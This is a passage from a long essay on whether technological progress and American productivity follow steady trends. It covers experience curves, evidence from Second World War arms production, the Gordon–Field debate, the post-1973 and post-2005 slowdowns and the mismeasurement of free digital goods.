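Kurzweil applied his argument about technology to the whole economy. He wrote in 2001 that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 percent a year and that its underlying growth rate would keep rising exponentially. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compared these claims with the record from 2002 to 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004 and in 2021, when the economy was rebounding from the pandemic.

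Kurzweil acknowledged in a 2024 book that measured productivity growth had slowed. He argued that GDP leaves out most of the value of free digital services. That may be true, but it doesn't make a forecast of measured growth more accurate. Even very fast progress in one sector may add little to GDP if people spend only a small share of their income on its products.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

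Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year, and later lowered his estimate of the pace. Researchers now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

log cost = constant − a × t

where t is time and a is the rate of improvement. The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright had proposed a different rule in 1936. Under Wright's law, cost depends on experience, which means the total number of units produced so far:

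log cost = constant − b × log Z

where Z is cumulative production. Wright found that the cost of an aircraft fell by about 20 percent each time cumulative production doubled, which corresponds to a b of 0.32.

If production experience lowers costs, a government can make solar panels cheaper by buying more of them, but not if costs fall only with time.

But the two laws can both hold, as *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) points out. If cumulative production doubles every four years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, the cost falls by 5.4 percent every year, which is the kind of constant yearly decline that Moore's law describes. Output of most successful products grows roughly exponentially, so the two laws usually fit the same data about equally well.

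Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because falling prices attract buyers. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) illustrates this with a model that Nordhaus published in 2014. Suppose experience has no effect on cost, which falls by 5 percent a year for other reasons. Sales grow by 5 percent a year because of the lower price and by another 5 percent because of rising demand. A researcher who compares cost with experience will see costs fall half as fast as experience grows, and will wrongly conclude that each doubling of experience cuts the cost by 29 percent.

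### How well the two laws forecast

Researchers can compare the laws by fitting each one to the data available at a past date and checking its forecasts against what happened next. Béla Nagy and co-authors did this for 62 technologies in 2013. Their summary, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), is that Wright's law forecasts best but "Moore's law is not far behind". *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports an equally small advantage for Wright's law. The errors of the two laws usually have the same sign and a similar size, so this advantage is only weak evidence of which law describes the real cause.

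Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used data on 53 technologies to estimate how wrong such forecasts tend to be. They model the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which is the same unit-root equation except that each year's shock is related to the next. Their formula for the likely size of forecast errors fit the actual errors well across technologies and horizons. So a technology can improve predictably on average even though its shocks are permanent.

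The forecasts can still err in the same direction for a whole group of technologies. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test on six energy technologies in which expert forecasts and forecasts from both laws tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

### American arms production as an experiment

To separate the effect of time on cost from the effect of experience, researchers need products whose output rises and falls for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond and colleagues found many in American arms production during the Second World War, when military needs made orders soar and then drop. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had cut production sharply by the following spring. The hours of work per car kept falling despite the cut, which suggests that accumulated experience mattered more than the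 current rate of production.

Lafond and colleagues collected 152 monthly series on labour productivity, 124 of them from aircraft plants, early and late unit costs for 523 products, and ten indices of contract prices. They estimated how cost changed with experience and with time.

| | Average fall per month | Effect of doubling experience | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work per unit | 6.6 percent | −14 percent | 33 percent |
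| Unit cost | 0.8 percent | −4 percent | 60 percent |
| Contract prices | 0.8 percent | −7 percent | 54 percent |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time contributed about equally to the fall in costs, and they repeat this in the published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022). The evidence for the effect of experience is solid for hours of work but weaker for prices. When they let each branch of the War Department have its own time trend, the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, although the margin of error was large. The results also depend on an estimate of how much experience firms had before the war, and other plausible estimates raise time's share to as much as 70 percent.

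In the first row of the table, the effect attributed to time would by itself have raised output per hour by about 30 percent a year, more than ten times the normal peacetime rate. This effect must include new machinery, wartime research and methods that spread from plant to plant, and the war itself brought about much of this. The study therefore separates the effect of a product's own experience from that of everything else, but it doesn't show how much output per hour would have risen without the war.

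Another difficulty, raised by Ilzetzki (2023) in *Learning by Necessity*, is that the military gave more orders to the plants it expected to deliver quickly, so a plant could gain experience because it was productive. Lafond and colleagues admit that this may affect their data on individual firms. Ilzetzki avoids the problem by using only the part of a plant's orders that he could predict from other plants' output of the same broad type of aircraft, such as fighters or bombers. That output depended on military strategy, not on how well the plant itself was run.

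He found that each 1 percent increase in demand raised a plant's total factor productivity by about a third of a percent. Over the following year, the gains were 60 to 100 percent larger in plants that were already working close to capacity. Those plants could not just add shifts, so they moved from near-handmade production to production lines, sent work to subcontractors and did more to reduce absences and quitting. This explains how a factory can produce far more than planners think possible. In 1940 many people thought President Roosevelt's target of 50,000 aircraft for the whole war was out of reach, but the industry made about twice that number in 1944 alone. A firm can switch from handmade production to a production line only once, however, so these changes mainly raised the level of productivity rather than its long-run growth rate.

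### Whether the war raised American productivity

The gains in arms factories would matter for the long-run trend only if they carried over to the peacetime economy. Demand for bombers had collapsed by 1946, but production methods and research could have other uses.

The best evidence for a lasting effect concerns research. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat traced the inventions funded by the government's wartime research contractor, the Office of Scientific Research and Development. Places that received more of this research went on to produce more patents and high-technology jobs until at least the 1970s, and American invention as a whole shifted towards the fields the office had funded. But like the studies of bombed Japanese cities, this one compares places with one another, so some of the gain may have been offset by losses in places that would otherwise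 have attracted the same scientists.

For the economy as a whole, Robert Gordon of Northwestern University argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the war taught firms to produce more efficiently and that they kept the lessons. The economic historian Alexander Field argues the opposite. In his account the great advances came during the 1930s, and the war diverted engineers and investment to products with little civilian use. Nintil gives the growth rates of total factor productivity that each of them calculates:

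| | 1929–41 | 1941–48 |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon | 1.8 percent a year | 3.4 percent a year |
| Field | 3.0 percent a year | 2.0 percent a year |

Compounded over the 19 years, Gordon's figures give a rise of 57 percent and Field's a rise of 64 percent. The two estimates differ mainly in timing, which is hard to determine partly because productivity looks low when factories are half idle, and the economy had not fully recovered by 1941. An economist who corrects for this will credit more of the progress to the 1930s.

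Nintil gives Field an 80 percent chance of being broadly right, partly for the modest reasons that Field's paper came later and he could work from Gordon's calculations. Nintil's more useful evidence is that several technologies, including batteries, car engines and electric lighting, improved at about the same pace before, during and after the war. Federal research spending rose from about 0.13 percent of GDP in 1937 to 0.7 percent in 1953, but most technologies with long records showed no obvious acceleration. Whichever of them is right, Gordon and Field both find fast productivity growth across the years of depression and war taken together, which helps to explain why American income could return to its earlier trend.

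### Steep trends and successive S-curves

Technology charts look smooth partly because their trends are steep. Suppose the cost of computing falls by 45 percent a year on a logarithmic scale, with permanent yearly shocks of 20 percent. After 50 years, the cost will typically be above or below its trend by a factor of about four, but that gap is only 6 percent of the total change on the chart. If GDP grows by 2 percent a year with shocks of 5 percent, the gap is 35 percent of the total change, so computing would look much smoother than GDP even though its shocks were four times as large.

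Kurzweil argues that each technology follows an S-curve, in which progress is slow at first, then fast, then levels off as the technology nears its physical limits. He says the overall trend continues because a new technology takes over each time. The dates in Nordhaus's data fit this account. Vacuum tubes were in use from 1942 to 1961, transistors from 1956 to 1979 and microprocessors from 1971, so each new technology overlapped with the one it replaced.

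Firms also have good reason to look for a replacement when the old technology stalls. But the overall line is straight only if each new technology arrives at about the right time and brings about as large an improvement as the one before. The theory guarantees neither, so it describes a smooth trend better than it explains one.

### Averaging over many inventions

An economy contains thousands of technologies, and their irregularities can cancel out. Suppose that in each industry an invention raises productivity by 10 percent, and that inventions arrive at random, on average once every five years. Average growth is 2 percent a year. In a single industry, a decade may bring no inventions or five. In a large economy the decades look much more alike:

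| Number of equally large industries | Typical range of average yearly growth over a decade |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 to 3.4 percent |
| 10 | 1.6 to 2.4 percent |
| 100 | 1.9 to 2.1 percent |
| 1,000 | 1.96 to 2.04 percent |

The ranges are one standard deviation either side of 2 percent. They shrink with the square root of the number of industries if the industries' luck is independent. If the correlation between every pair of industries is just 0.1, adding more industries can't narrow the range beyond about 1.6 to 2.4 percent. A few inventions far more important than the rest would also limit how much the range narrows.

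Averaging across industries therefore explains why the irregular arrival of inventions hardly shows in GDP. It doesn't explain why the average growth rate is 2 percent, or why a depression or a war has no lasting effect, since those hit most industries at once.

### Accumulated effort and the search for ideas

A better explanation for recovery from shocks is that technology depends on all past effort, and a few bad years are a small part of that. Wright's law is the simplest case. If a product's output grows by 10 percent a year with random swings of 20 percent, a formula that Lafond and colleagues use implies that its cumulative production swings by only about 4.5 percent a year. With Wright's b of 0.32, its cost swings by about 1.4 percent a year.

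In 1997, Samuel Kortum applied similar reasoning to research. In his model, researchers draw ideas at random, and an idea is useful only if it beats the best one so far. Suppose the chance that an idea is better than x is proportional to x^(−κ), so that very good ideas are rare but not vanishingly rare. The best of N ideas is then proportional to N^(1/κ). If κ is 2 and the number of ideas tried grows by 4 percent a year, technology improves by 2 percent a year.

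The model also explains why steady progress needs ever more researchers. After N attempts, the chance that the next idea is the best yet is about 1 in N. If N grows by 4 percent a year, a given product gets a better technique about four times a century, whether researchers have tried a thousand ideas or a million. This result explains the pattern that interested Kortum, in which the number of patents stayed roughly flat while research grew. Each product improves in occasional jumps, but averaging over many products makes total progress smooth.

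If all research instead stops for five years and then resumes at the level it would have reached anyway, the same numbers put technology about 10 percent below its old path at first. The gap narrows to 4 percent after another 20 years and to 1 percent after 50, because the later research is much larger than the research that was lost. This is one reason an economy might make up for delayed invention after a war, provided that research returns to its earlier path.

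Kortum's model depends on a questionable assumption about how common very good ideas are. If they are rarer than Kortum assumes, growth in the number of ideas tried produces smaller and smaller percentage gains. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Charles Jones, 2023) offers a possible solution, based on the fact that new ideas are often combinations of old ones. Just 20 ingredients allow about a million combinations. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, the number of combinations grows so much faster that technology can still improve at a steady percentage rate. But researchers must then find the good combinations among a rapidly growing number of bad ones, and Jones's model largely assumes that they can.

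### Targets and the trends that survived

Moore's law may also have stayed on track because the industry planned around it. Kurzweil quotes Randy Isaac of IBM, who described it as "a set of industry expectations and goals". Chipmakers and their suppliers published joint roadmaps from the 1990s, and a firm that expected its rivals to double their transistor counts in two years had to do the same. Shared targets can make progress steadier because each supplier knows when its part has to be ready, though firms still miss them when the engineering becomes too hard. The targets cannot have started the trend, since Nordhaus finds that the cost of computing was already falling rapidly from 1945, 20 years before Moore's article.

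Finally, people remember the trends that lasted. Suppose that 1,000 technologies each improve steadily and that one in five of the remaining trends breaks each decade. After 50 years, about 330 are still intact. An observer who studies only those will conclude that technology trends almost never break.

Aircraft speed is a clear example of a trend that stopped. The DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 200 miles an hour, and the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, at about 600. If speeds had kept tripling every 22 years, airliners today would fly at over 15,000 miles an hour. Instead, they fly slightly slower than the 707. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976, but it used too much fuel and made too much noise to replace ordinary jets, and airlines retired it in 2003. The cost of building coal-fired power stations fell for most of the twentieth century, until about 1970, and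 then rose for two decades.

Even within computing, some trends ended. The clock speed of processors, the number of steps they perform per second, rose quickly until about 2005 and has risen little since. The cost of computation kept falling because chipmakers began putting several processors on one chip. Kurzweil had argued in 2001 that computation per dollar was a better measure than the size or number of transistors, with good reason, since users care about what they get for their money. But someone who chooses the measure afterwards will usually find one that is still improving.

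The same objection applies less to the GDP record, because GDP still includes technologies that have stalled. Airliners stopped getting faster in the late 1950s, but American productivity grew rapidly until 1973 because so many other industries were still improving.

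## 1973 to 2016: the productivity slowdown and the Great Stagnation argument

American productivity growth fell by almost half in the early 1970s. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, puts the growth of output per hour at 2.7 percent a year from 1947 to 1973 and 1.5 percent from 1974 to 1994. It revived to 2.8 percent between 1995 and 2004, then dropped to 1.3 percent between 2005 and 2015. The official growth accounts for American business, which use slightly different dates, divide the growth in each period among its sources:

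| | 1948–60 | 1960–73 | 1973–81 | 1981–97 | 1997–2005 | 2005–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, yearly growth (percent) | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Points from TFP | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Points from more capital per hour | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Points from a more skilled workforce | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for most of the change in productivity growth, and it stopped growing between 1973 and 1981. Capital seems to explain about a third of the slowdown after 2005, but that depends on the accounting method. Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic (2023), in *The Productivity Slowdown in Advanced Economies*, use the capital-output ratio instead, as Jones does, and find that TFP explains the whole slowdown.

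According to Fernald and colleagues, tests that search for changes in productivity growth date these changes to early 1973, late 1995 and early 2006, and the evidence for three breaks is significant at the 1 percent level. Ben-David and colleagues found no break in American growth in the 1970s, but they tested GDP per person, which slowed much less than productivity.

Economists have never agreed on why productivity growth slowed in 1973. Many blamed the rise in oil prices, but growth stayed low after oil became cheap again in 1986. Fernald estimated in 1999 that building the interstate highways had considerably raised productivity growth in the 1950s and 1960s. That boost ended once the network was finished, as with any level effect. Zvi Griliches pointed out in 1994 that the slowdown was concentrated in industries whose output is hard to measure, so part of it may not have been real.

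### Europe and Japan

Productivity growth also fell in Europe and Japan after 1973, from a much higher rate. Much of that fall was inevitable as they caught up with the United States. Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat (2018), in *Long-Term Growth and Productivity Trends*, describe a large wave of productivity growth from electricity, the combustion engine and chemicals. It reached Europe and Japan several decades after the United States, with a somewhat shorter delay in Britain. A smaller wave came from information technology. In their figures, it raised American growth between 1995 and 2005, had a limited effect in Britain and never reached the euro area or Japan.

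Newer data weaken the claim that Europe missed the new technology, though the slowdown in its output per hour is better established. Fernald and colleagues find that TFP growth picked up in Germany and France after 1995, while output per hour slowed because capital and skills contributed less. The 2009 edition of the main European dataset put German capital growth at 3.4 percent a year between 1995 and 2007, but the 2021 edition puts it at 1.8 percent. Slower capital growth means more of the growth in output is attributed to TFP, so the estimate of German TFP growth rose from 0.7 to 1.1 percent a year. The American estimate rose only from 1.2 to 1.3 percent, so revisions removed more than half of the American lead over Germany.

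Syverson compared 30 countries and found that output per hour grew more slowly in 2005–14 than in 1995–2004 in all of them except Spain. Average growth fell from 2.58 to 1.38 percent a year. Cette, Fernald and Mojon (2020), in *Long-run TFP Growth*, adjusted for better measures of workers' skills and machinery in the United States, the euro area, Britain and Japan, but most of the slowdown remained unexplained.

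### Computers and electric motors

The first slowdown came just as businesses were buying computers. In a July 1987 *New York Times* book review, Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere, but in the productivity statistics" (quoted by Bergeaud and colleagues).

Computers added little to growth partly because they were a small share of business capital. An input's contribution to output growth is roughly its own growth rate multiplied by its share of income. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated in 1994 that computers made up about 2 percent of the capital stock of American business. If computers earned about 1 percent of business income, a stock of them growing by 25 percent a year would have added only a quarter of a percentage point to annual output growth.

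In 1990 the economic historian Paul David suggested that firms had not yet learned to use computers well, and compared computers with electric motors. A working dynamo existed by 1868, but manufacturers did not fully exploit electric power until the 1920s and 1930s. A steam-powered factory drove all its machines from one engine through overhead shafts and belts. The first owners to buy electric motors often just replaced the engine and kept the shafts, which saved fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up cheaper single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the others. Few owners would scrap a working factory to do this, so the change took decades.

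The revival after 1995 seemed to prove David right. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, trace it to the computer industry and to businesses that reorganised around computers. Wholesalers and retailers used computers to hold less stock, waste less and employ fewer people. By the mid-2000s firms had made the easier changes. The official price of information technology, which fell by 6 percent a year during the boom, was now falling by only 1 percent a year. Ten years of growth at 2.8 percent instead of 1.5 left output per hour about 14 percent higher. Growth then returned to roughly its old rate, so the boom looks like a level effect.

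Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT returned to the idea of delayed gains in *The Second Machine Age* (2014). They argued that digital technology was still improving fast and that inventors could combine its parts in ever more ways, but that firms needed years to reorganise around it, so slow growth was to be expected in the meantime. Syverson adds that the gains from electricity and the combustion engine came in several waves, so the boom of 1995–2004 need not be the last one from computers.

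The analogy can't settle the matter because its prediction depends on the starting date. If we count 50 to 60 years from the first commercial computers in 1951, the gains should have peaked between 2001 and 2011, and the best may be over. If we count from the microprocessor in 1971, the peak falls between 2021 and 2031. People also remember electricity as an example because it succeeded. Syverson (2018), in *Why Is Productivity Growth Slow?*, lists false hopes as a possible explanation and accepts that some past technologies disappointed.

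### Cowen on land, schooling and technology

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, named the slowdown in his book *The Great Stagnation* (2011). His main evidence was median family income, which more than doubled after inflation between 1947 and 1973, then rose only 22 percent in the next 31 years. Cowen argued that the United States had grown fast by picking "low-hanging fruit", and that most of it was gone by the 1970s.

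Free land was part of this fruit. Settlers could farm fertile soil at little cost, which raised output directly and forced employers in the east to pay enough to keep their workers. But land cannot explain the timing of the slowdown, because most of the good land was gone by about 1900, as Hansen stressed in 1938, and productivity grew fastest after that.

The end of the rise in schooling fits the dates better. The share of young Americans who finished high school rose from about 6 percent in 1900 to around 80 percent by the late 1960s, then stopped rising. Cowen reasoned that a country gains a great deal when clever children who would have left school at 14 go to college instead, and much less when it persuades the last reluctant students to stay on. But the effect on growth is slow, because better-schooled young workers take about 40 years to replace everyone older. In the official accounts,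 a more skilled workforce added 0.3 percentage points a year to growth between 1981 and 1997, compared with 0.1 points between 1960 and 1973. Schooling therefore softened the first slowdown, but the fact that it stopped rising is a good reason to expect slower growth in the future.

Most of the argument therefore depends on technology. An American household in the early 1950s could already have electric light, a refrigerator, a telephone, a television and a car. Cowen thought that, apart from the internet, most later products improved on things people already had. He also thought that official figures overstated recent growth, because statisticians value much of what governments, hospitals and schools produce at its cost, whether or not the extra spending achieves anything.

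Median income is a questionable measure of innovation, since it can stagnate because the rich receive more of the gains. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* cites a study in which workers' pay rose 63 percent between 1972 and 2013 while productivity rose 76 percent. If productivity had kept growing at 2.7 percent a year, it would have risen almost 200 percent. For workers as a group, slow productivity growth therefore mattered far more than the gap between productivity and pay. The median worker's pay also grew more slowly than that of higher earners, which Cowen's theory does not explain.

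Cowen expected new science to end the stagnation eventually, partly because China and India were training many more researchers.

### Gordon on inventions that can happen only once

Robert Gordon developed the technological argument in much more detail. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* he traced the fast growth of 1920 to 1970 to a cluster of inventions from the late nineteenth century, including electricity, the combustion engine, running water and sewers, modern chemicals and drugs, and the telephone. He estimates that TFP grew about 0.5 percent a year from 1890 to 1920, 1.9 percent from 1920 to 1970, 0.6 percent from 1970 to 1994, 1.0 percent from 1994 to 2004 and 0.4 percent from 2004 to 2014.

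Gordon mainly argues that many of these changes can happen only once. Piped water freed women from carrying tons of water into the house each year. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet and then stopped getting faster. Once heating and air conditioning keep a room comfortable all year, there is little left to gain. Clean water and medicine prevented most of the deaths of young children that had kept life expectancy low.

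Every invention happens only once, including those that made 1920–70 so productive. Growth slows only if new inventions matter less than the old ones, which is much harder to establish. Gordon's evidence is that the older inventions changed almost everything households spent money on, from food and clothing to transport and health, while most progress since 1970 has been in entertainment, communication and computing. This describes the past four decades well but is weaker as a prediction, because in 1938 Hansen could not see a great new industry coming either.

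Joel Mokyr, Gordon's colleague at Northwestern, replied that science had acquired far better tools. In the seventeenth century the telescope and microscope let people see things they could not have discovered by reasoning, and much of later technology grew out of what they found. Mokyr saw the same promise in gene sequencing, powerful microscopes and computers that can search enormous amounts of data. Even if the easy discoveries have been made, better tools can help scientists make harder ones. Many scientists share this confidence, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why economists and scientists disagree on long-term growth*, although practical uses are slow to follow. Mokyr's argument is a reason to expect discoveries, but it includes no estimate of how much they will add to output. Computers had been changing research for decades by 2016, and TFP growth was still low.

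Evidence from individual firms gives a different reason to doubt Gordon. If technology had run out of gains, the most advanced firms should have slowed down first. Bergeaud and colleagues describe an OECD study in which leading firms did not slow after 2000 while other firms fell further behind, and a study of French firms that also found no slowdown among the leaders. But researchers usually measure a firm's productivity by its revenue, so a firm that can charge high prices looks more productive than it is. In the French study, however, the other firms were catching up with the leaders as fast as before.

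Bergeaud and colleagues suggest that low interest rates were partly to blame. Cheap borrowing keeps weak firms in business and makes low-return projects worth starting, which lowers productivity growth. Slow growth then lowers interest rates further. Most of the evidence for this comes from Spain, Italy and Portugal, and studies of Germany, France and Norway found no such link. Low rates are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for a slowdown that hit nearly every rich country.

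Gordon assumes innovation will be slow from 2015 to 2040, and he lowers his growth forecast further for what he calls headwinds: an ageing population, schooling that has stopped improving, rising inequality and government debt.

| Measure | Forecast yearly growth | What lowers it at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 1.2 percent | Slow innovation and less progress in schooling |
| GDP per person | 0.8 percent | Fewer hours per person as baby boomers retire |
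| Median income per person | 0.4 percent | A growing share of income for the rich |
| Median income after taxes and benefits | 0.3 percent | Higher taxes or lower benefits to control the debt |

At 0.8 percent a year, GDP per person would rise 22 percent in 25 years, compared with 64 percent at the old 2 percent rate. Only ageing and schooling lower average growth in this forecast. Inequality and debt affect how much of the growth reaches the median household, and governments could change both. Ageing is the most predictable of these four factors, because the people who will retire by 2040 are already adults.

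Gordon's forecast for output per hour is less pessimistic than it sounds, since it is close to the 1.3 percent Syverson reports for 2005–15. Gordon averaged the slow periods since 1970, leaving out the boom around 2000, and made a deduction for schooling. A forecaster would have missed the boom by using this method in 1994, and the slump by assuming in 2004 that the boom would continue. Brynjolfsson, who expected a second boom, later made a public bet with Gordon on productivity growth in the 2020s.

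### Whether statistics miss free digital goods

Search engines, maps, videos and social networks are free to users and barely appear in GDP. The apparent slowdown in productivity growth after 2004 may therefore reflect only a failure to count this new output. The Harvard economist Martin Feldstein believed that official figures substantially understated productivity growth over the previous 60 years.

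He may have been right about that, but measurement error can explain a slowdown only if the error grows. If statisticians miss half a percentage point of growth every year, true growth falls by exactly as much as measured growth does. Byrne and colleagues recall that in the 1990s a commission led by Michael Boskin already estimated that official figures missed half a point or more of growth a year from new and better products. Official price indexes left out video recorders and mobile phones until about a decade after they appeared, when their prices had already fallen by around 80 percent.

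The amount to be explained is also very large. Syverson calculated that if productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate, Americans would have produced $2.7 trillion more in 2015 while working the same number of hours. That is 15 percent of GDP, or $8,400 per person. Byrne and colleagues estimated $3 trillion for the business sector alone.

Syverson then brought published estimates of the internet's value to its users up to date. Most measure consumer surplus, which is what people would have been willing to pay minus what they did pay:

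| How researchers estimated the value | Surplus in 2015 | Share of the missing $2.7 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Households switching from dial-up to broadband | $17–26 billion | up to 1 percent |
| Household demand for broadband, two studies | $54–96 billion | 2–4 percent |
| Detailed records of household broadband use | up to $132 billion | 5 percent |
| Value of the time people spend online, gains since 2004 | $842 billion | 31 percent |

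The last figure is a high estimate, based on the assumption that people value all their leisure, nearly 11 hours a day, at the average after-tax wage. Even so, it leaves more than two-thirds of the gap unexplained.

Other patterns count against the idea. The slowdown was no larger in countries where more households had broadband or where the technology industry was bigger. To fill the whole gap, the output of American computer, information and software industries would have had to grow almost fivefold between 2004 and 2015, but official figures show a rise of 64 percent. Cowen also rejected this defence of the digital economy. In *Productivity slowdown or measurement problem?* (2016), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, he noted that digital industries made up only 7.7 percent of GDP in 2004, about half the size of the gap.

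If firms were paying people to make products and then giving the products away, total income should exceed measured output. Syverson found that it did after 2004, by an average of 0.4 percent of GDP a year. But the gap opened in 1998, in the middle of the boom, and it came from unusually high profits rather than wages.

Byrne and colleagues instead corrected the official figures one item at a time. They found that statisticians did underestimate improvements in computers and communications equipment. But the United States made much more of this equipment itself before 2004, so correcting the error raises growth during the boom more than growth afterwards and makes the slowdown slightly larger. Accounting for better internet access, online shopping, and shale oil and gas adds a little to recent growth. Together with a correction for imports, these adjustments narrow the slowdown by only about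 0.2 percentage points, out of more than 1.75.

Byrne and colleagues also valued free services by treating advertising as a payment, in which viewers watch adverts in return for videos or search results. This raises the level of GDP by about half a percent when television and newspapers are included, and changes growth by less than a hundredth of a percentage point a year. A much larger estimate by Brynjolfsson and Joo Hee Oh, based on time spent online, would add 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. Byrne and colleagues leave it out because GDP covers what the market produces. Someone who buys a football and plays with their children gets far more value from it than they paid, and GDP has never counted the difference.

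Living standards could therefore have risen faster than GDP. But this doesn't explain the slowdown in market productivity, which also occurred in industries whose output is fairly easy to count, such as retailing and most of manufacturing. The measurement argument is more plausible for the 1970s, because Griliches found that slowdown mainly in industries whose output is hard to measure.

### Whether the 2008 crisis caused the second slowdown

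The 2008 financial crisis is an obvious possible cause of the weak growth that followed. Firms that cannot borrow cut spending on research and new equipment, and Cerra and Saxena had found that countries rarely regain the output they lose in banking crises. Fernald and colleagues compared this explanation, a shock shared across countries, with a shared slowdown in trend growth that began before the crisis.

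The timing in the United States suggests that the slowdown began before the recession. TFP growth was slower from the end of 2004 to the end of 2007 than it was from 2007 to 2019, and the level of TFP had been falling for almost two years before the recession began. Some economists described the slower pace in papers written before the crisis, and professional forecasters had begun to lower their long-run expectations.

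Equitable Growth's *I Draw a Different Message from John Fernald's Calculations than He Does* (2014) objects that, by Fernald's own estimate, potential output, the amount the economy can produce without overheating, grew by a healthy 3.2 percent a year from the start of 2003 to the end of 2007 and by only 1.45 percent afterwards. But the first period includes the last two years of the boom, 2003 and 2004, when output per hour grew by 3.8 and 2.9 percent, according to official figures. It then grew by 2.2, 1.1 and 1.7 percent in the next three years. Potential output also depends on how many people want to work, which productivity does not measure. The objection still has some force, because output per hour grew by only about 0.8 percent a year from 2011 to 2018, more slowly than just before the crisis.

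Nicholas Oulton and María Sebastiá-Barriel found that financial crises in rich countries permanently lower GDP per person because fewer people work, while TFP typically recovers. In developing countries, TFP suffers as well. Other studies of deep recessions in rich countries also find lasting harm to employment but little to productivity. But researchers at the International Monetary Fund concluded that the 2008 crisis hurt TFP in some countries by reducing investment in things like software and by keeping money from the best firms, though they too describe a slowdown that had already begun.

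The European evidence does not settle whether the financial crisis caused the productivity slowdown. Productivity growth in Britain, France and Germany fell sharply around 2007, which is consistent with the crisis being responsible. But new methods take three or four years to spread from American to European industries, so an American slowdown in 2005 would have reached Europe at about the same time. Inklaar (2020), in *Does Disappointing European Productivity Growth Reflect a Slowing Trend?*, adds that Europe's underlying TFP growth was already low before the crisis. Fernald and colleagues attribute the slowdown mainly to the common trend but allow that the crisis made it worse in some countries. The American evidence supports them, because the slowdown there began before the recession.

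### How GDP per person stayed near its trend

If productivity growth fell by almost half after 1973, the 2 percent line for GDP per person should have bent sharply. It bent only a little, because

growth of GDP per person = growth of output per hour + growth of hours worked per person

Gordon's figures for the United States, in percent a year, show how the two parts moved:

| | Output per hour | Hours per person | GDP per person |
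|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1920 | 1.79 | 0.05 | 1.84 |
| 1920–70 | 2.82 | −0.41 | 2.41 |
| 1970–2014 | 1.62 | 0.15 | 1.77 |

Between 1920 and 1970, a shorter working week, longer schooling and more retirement reduced hours worked per person. After 1970, baby boomers and women entering paid work raised them. The share of women in the labour force rose from 43 percent in 1970 to 60 percent in 1999. Productivity growth was 1.2 percentage points lower after 1970 than between 1920 and 1970, but the rise in hours offset almost half of that, so growth in GDP per person fell by only 0.64 points.

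Schooling can hide a slowdown in technology in the same way. Suppose that TFP, in Jones's units, adds 1.7 percentage points to annual growth in GDP per person, schooling adds 0.3 and hours add nothing, for a total of 2 percent. TFP's contribution then falls to 1.1 points, while schooling's rises to 0.5 and that of hours rises to 0.4. GDP per person still grows by 2 percent, although technological progress has slowed by more than a third. Once everyone who wants a job has one and young workers are no better schooled than those who retire, growth drops to 1.1 percent.

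*Why Growth Is Getting Harder* describes how hours, skills, capital and total factor productivity offset one another's weak periods during the twentieth century, then all weakened together after 2000. *Industry growth patterns* (2025), a *Monthly Labor Review* article, also finds that national hours worked have grown more slowly since 2000. American GDP rose 19 percent between 2007 and 2018 and the population rose about 8.5 percent, so GDP per person grew by roughly 10 percent. At 2 percent a year, it would have grown by 24 percent. By 2018, GDP per person was therefore about 12 percent below a 2 percent trend line drawn from 2007, though starting the line at the peak of a boom makes the shortfall look somewhat larger. On a logarithmic chart that starts in 1870, the gap is about 4 percent of the chart's height.

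### Whether 1920–1970 was the exception

Gordon's table also suggests that the slowdown of the 1970s was a return to normal. Output per hour grew by 1.79 percent a year before 1920 and 1.62 percent after 1970, and was much faster only in the half-century between. Bergeaud and colleagues estimate similar early growth of 1.5 percent a year between 1890 and 1913.

The early data are good enough to show that growth was fastest between 1920 and 1970. A 10 percent error in the 1870 estimate could change whether the first or last period grew faster, but it could not account for the extra percentage point of growth in the middle period.

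The years after 2005 are harder to call normal. Byrne and colleagues note that American TFP grew about as fast after the recession as it had before 1995, so the boom around 2000 may have been the unusual period. But Bergeaud and colleagues find that growth across the rich countries has been lower since the crisis than at any time in the twentieth century. This is partly because Europe and Japan can no longer grow quickly by copying, but that doesn't explain why growth at the frontier was so slow.

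Normal productivity growth would not be enough to restore 2 percent annual growth in GDP per person. That rate depended on exceptional productivity growth before 1970 and on people working more after that. If output per hour grew by 1.6 percent a year while ageing reduced hours per person by 0.4 percent a year, as Gordon expects, GDP per person would grow by only 1.2 percent a year.

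## 2016 to 2023: falling research productivity, linear growth and slower population growth

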